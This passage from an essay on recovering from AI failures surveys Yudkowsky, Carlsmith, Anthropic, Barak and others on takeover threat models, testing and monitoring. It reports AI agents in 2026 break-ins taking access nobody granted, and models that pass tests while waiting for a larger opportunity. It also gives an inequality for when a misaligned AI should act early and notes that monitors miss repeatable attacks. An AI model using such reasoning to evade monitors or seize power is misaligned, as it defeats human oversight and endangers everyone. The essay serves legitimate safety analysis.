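The third failure is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. It did not cover the Ardennes forest, because French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, giving them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell. Although French soldiers could learn from losing a skirmish, France had no chance to build a better line after losing the war.

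Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems teach people something. Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the experience of earlier probes. But he argues that people will not learn enough, especially because they understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood space.

Three chosen failures can't show how often this happens. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. It is less clear whether AI developers can find such conditions.

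### The first critical try

A try is critical if failing it would prevent another. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used this definition to distinguish critical tries from deadlines. An approaching asteroid sets a deadline, but if astronomers spot it early enough for two missions, engineers can learn from a failed first mission and try again. Launching a superintelligent AI is different because the AI might stop people from trying again.

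A critical try need not be dangerous. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a bottle of water, which would be fatal if the water were poisoned, but it almost never is. The danger depends on how likely failure is, as well as on whether it would be final.

In an analysis from 2024, Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means that they could disempower humanity if they tried. Until then, people are safe because the systems are not able to take over. Afterwards, they are safe only if the systems choose not to. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of advantage:

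| Type of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordinated | Several systems could take over if they worked together | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and stop systems from coordinating |
| Short-term correlated | People would lose power if many systems sought it at about the same time, even without a plan | Hard to avoid, since preventing coordination is not enough |
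| Long-term correlated | The same could happen over a longer period | Notice and stop each attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever gaining a unilateral advantage. But stopping a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent defenders, and these defenders might be able to overpower everyone else if they coordinated with the hacker. People could reduce this danger by using defensive tools that do not pursue goals of their own and whose workings they can check.

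Failures would be harder to correct if they happened close together. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and a second escapes in another country without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first if the second escapes six months later, but perhaps not if it escapes within a few days. A war or natural disaster could lead many systems to act at once, because each would have a better chance of succeeding. Copies of the same model would be especially likely to do so, since they would tend to respond to an event in the same way.

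### What people can learn from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects people to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures before they face one they can't recover from. Sam Marks, another researcher, has suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers study the problem while it is still easy to detect. The break-ins of 2026 gave developers such a chance, although OpenAI's first repairs were not enough.

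The main objection is that small steps help only if each one reveals something about the next. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Testing bombs with a tenth and then a fifth of its power would help them only if the smaller explosions showed some sign of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project added that rockets and cars are easier for engineers because they do not try to work out whether they are being tested. A capable AI might try to, and could then behave differently outside the test.

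Learning also takes time. Christiano calls AI progress slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had recently spoken to him, Christiano now thinks slow progress is only 40% likely. If this second-hand report is accurate, one of the best-known defenders of learning from earlier failures thinks there will probably be less time for it than he once hoped.

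### An AI might also get only one try

Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay used this to point out that having a single try makes things difficult for both sides. A single try can even help the weaker side. A side with a 30% chance of winning a single contest has only about a 16% chance of winning a best-of-five series. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, people catch a misaligned system called Agent-4 on its first attempt. Agent-4 would have done better if it could have started again knowing how they caught it.

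An AI that wants power may also be unable to wait for the perfect moment. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that further training might change the AI's goals, so it might act early, while people could still stop it. A simple inequality shows when acting early would make sense for the AI:

p₁ > s × p₂

Here p₁ is the AI's chance of success now, p₂ is its chance later, and s is the chance that it will still exist with the same goals. If its chance of success is 10% now and 90% later, it should act now only if s is below about 11%. Developers often replace models, but the AI loses little by waiting if its replacement is likely to share its goals. People therefore can't count on seeing an early, clumsy attempt that would alert them to the danger.

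The two sides also have different amounts to lose. When one AI fails, other AI systems may still try, but people might lose everything the first time one succeeds. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. People would be safe only if later attempts became much less likely to succeed, which again depends on how much people learn from the earlier ones.

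### Catching misaligned models before they do harm

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for developers who do not fully understand alignment. They train a model and examine it with several largely independent methods, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke it into behaving badly. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and train again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if necessary.

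The plan depends on at least one method catching a dangerous model before it does permanent harm. How much a passing result means also depends on how often training goes wrong:

share of passing models that are misaligned = (m × e) / (m × e + 1 − m)

Here m is the chance that a round of training produces a misaligned model, and e is the share of misaligned models that the tests miss. Aligned models always pass. Suppose the tests miss 5% of misaligned models. If half of all rounds produce a misaligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of rounds do, 83% of the models that pass are misaligned, because nearly every model tested is misaligned.

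Repeating the process can also make the tests less reliable. Developers who keep changing the training until a model passes may select one that is good at passing instead of one that is aligned. Anthropic thinks a developer with many excellent tests might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but one with only two or three might fail after a handful of rounds.

Thorough testing before release could plausibly have caught almost all the naturally occurring misalignment that Anthropic had seen when it published the plan. The break-ins of 2026 are consistent with this because they happened during tests. But Anthropic took months to notice some of them, and METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

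The plan is for AI at roughly the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the plan to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, which may be harder to align and may get past the tests in ways no human tester thought of. The company hopes that human-level AI will by then be doing much of the safety research. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts there will be a convenient gap for that research. He expects that by the time an AI can do superhuman safety research, people will be using powerful AI widely, including where it could do great harm.

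### Could other AI systems protect people?

Barak's own approach relies on detection and on several layers of defence. An attacker has to get past a model's refusal only once, but has to evade a monitor on every harmful request. A monitor that detects only 3% of harmful requests still has a 95% chance of detecting at least one of a hundred such requests.

Repeated monitoring works only if each check has an independent chance of catching an attack. Anthropic's monitoring missed the same half of its simulated attacks every time, and an AI that found an attack the monitor misses could use it repeatedly.

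Barak also argues that humanity could survive a superintelligent AI that wanted to harm it, because the damage depends on how powerful the AI is relative to everyone else. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. Barak agrees that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. But if aligned systems had much more computing power than misaligned ones, they could discover new dangers first and give people time to prepare. Barak therefore wants developers to always devote a large, fixed share of their computing power to safety.

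Barak adds that the difficulty of very large attacks may grow faster than their size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many small attacks. Worms are an exception, because infecting 75,000 machines took Slammer's author no more work than infecting 100. Barak's point is more convincing for attacks that need factories, weapons or many human helpers.

The argument also depends on most of the powerful systems being aligned. If developers train them in similar ways, they may share a flaw. In that case, adding more systems would not help, just as adding identical directory servers would not have helped Maersk. Yudkowsky argues that if nobody knows how to align any superintelligence, several of them would negotiate a deal among themselves and have no reason to spare people. Barak does not assume that the defenders will be aligned by default, and wants researchers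 to develop ways to ensure that they are. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can avoid a world full of misaligned systems, and less about what that world would be like.

### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an untrustworthy system would ever get that much power. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable with less important ones, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would not be given a factory to run. They consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

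"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research may also resolve the uncertainty about AI, but some of the most important measurements would require a system that is already dangerous.

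The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The break-ins of 2026 support part of each view. Developers stopped the tests and redesigned their safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, so deciding carefully what to entrust to AI would not have been enough. A system can also pass every small test because it is waiting for a larger opportunity.

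Their main policy recommendation is resilience, which means preparing before a failure so that it does less harm. They would strengthen the networks, laboratories and institutions that a dangerous AI would have to get through, instead of relying on the model to operate safely. These defences resemble Odlyzko's cross-checks outside the computer, and many would help whether the cause was a criminal, an accident or a misaligned AI.

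They also favour making powerful AI widely available, so that a weakness in one company's model does not affect everyone. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. However, governments cannot reverse the release of a model once its developer has published the weights.

### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because those institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For more than a century, around 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their income and much of the bargaining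 power they get from being able to strike.

Governments might also become less responsive. Some states that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Even dictators need obedient soldiers and police, but AI could replace those too.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why one part of society might not correct another. If people lose their wages, a government could support them with payments, but they would then depend on the government just when it needed them less. Companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. People could lose influence in these ways even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", and that nobody has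 a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account of slow decline includes the feedback that would worsen the decline but omits the feedback that would slow it. People organise, protest and change laws, and may do so merely because they expect a technology to harm them. Expectations also affect outcomes in a bank run, where customers' fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička thinks major social conflict could come before the decline and stop or redirect it.

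Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept such changes quietly, but resistance works only if they still have leverage. A strike can stop a factory that needs its workers, but not one that has already replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring people's loss of influence early, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and what share of economic output comes from AI.

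### Which of the four conditions fails

The table compares how the four conditions for recovery can fail in three scenarios: a sudden takeover attempt, a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, and a slow handover of decisions.

| Condition | Sudden takeover attempt | Model that waits until it is strong | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage ceiling | Possibly everyone's death | Possibly everyone's death | A permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction |
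| Containment time | Too short for people to respond | Starts late, because nobody knows anything is wrong | Long, with no clear beginning |
| Repair capacity | The AI may attack it first | Intact until the model acts | Shrinks as people lose skills and influence |
| Restorable state | May survive with nobody able to use it | Earlier versions may have the same aims | Offices and records may survive without people who can run them |

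In a sudden takeover attempt, the first thing people would lack is time to contain the AI, assuming it already has a decisive advantage and can use it faster than they can respond. Nobody yet has a reliable way to remove an AI from thousands of machines that nobody has listed, but the AI might still need factories, power stations or human helpers. If taking control of those took months, people could use the time to cut off its electricity or warn its helpers. The failure would then be survivable, though perhaps with terrible harm.

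If a model waits before acting on a dangerous aim, the main problem is finding a clean version to restore. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a model during training, and the model acquires a dangerous aim in the third. If staff discover it in the tenth and return to the ninth, they restore the same aim. The accountants' tapes had a similar problem after a month of hidden damage, but here the developer may not even be able to tell which copies are clean. The problem is worse if the model has helped train its successors or write the programs that monitor them.

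The developer can still recover from this failure if it discovers the aim before the model acts on it. Staff could go back to the second version, or to an older model too weak to be dangerous, and accept the loss of ability. The failure becomes unrecoverable only if the tests keep missing the aim and the model eventually becomes strong enough to prevent a return to an earlier version.

In a slow handover, people have plenty of time to correct a failure but gradually lose the ability to do it. Suppose a tax office's staff hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI every year. After ten years they make about 35% of the decisions, and after twenty years about 12%. Each step is small and might improve the service. But if the government then wanted to take back control, few people would know how to do the work, and they might need the AI to explain the rules. The office could avoid this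 by keeping enough trained staff to run it without AI, as airlines can do by making pilots practise flying by hand. Competition makes that difficult, because an organisation that keeps spare staff has higher costs than one that does not.

### Two ways to avoid a first critical try

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that a first critical try is dangerous only because it is both first and critical, so people can reduce the danger by changing either. They can make it less of a first by testing AI systems in conditions very close to the real ones, without the systems realising they are being tested. Monitoring and other protections can make the try less critical, so that people can still recover if the system turns out to be misaligned.

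Most of the dispute is about how much each approach can achieve. Marks thinks preparation with weaker systems could greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thinks the change to a system that could win will still be too large. Barak, and Narayanan and Kapoor, put more weight on keeping enough power outside any dangerous system to contain it.

Small differences in these estimates matter because there may be several critical tries. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so developers would have to get alignment right each time until they found a method that kept working. If the tries are independent and people succeed at each with probability s, their chance of succeeding at all k of them is:

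sᵏ

Kokotajlo guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if there were no other problems, such as companies racing one another. If the tries were independent, people would have a 44% chance of passing two and a 13% chance of passing five. If preparation raised the chance for each try to 95%, they would have a 77% chance of passing all five. The tries would not be independent, however, since an aligned AI could help align the next one and a misaligned AI could sabotage it.

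Developers can partly test how much they learn from weaker systems. Before training a new model, they could experiment on the current one to predict how the new one will behave, including when it believes nobody is watching, and check the predictions after training. Predictions that stayed accurate as models became more capable would support Marks's view, while frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky's. But even a long run of accurate predictions would cover only models that could not yet take over.
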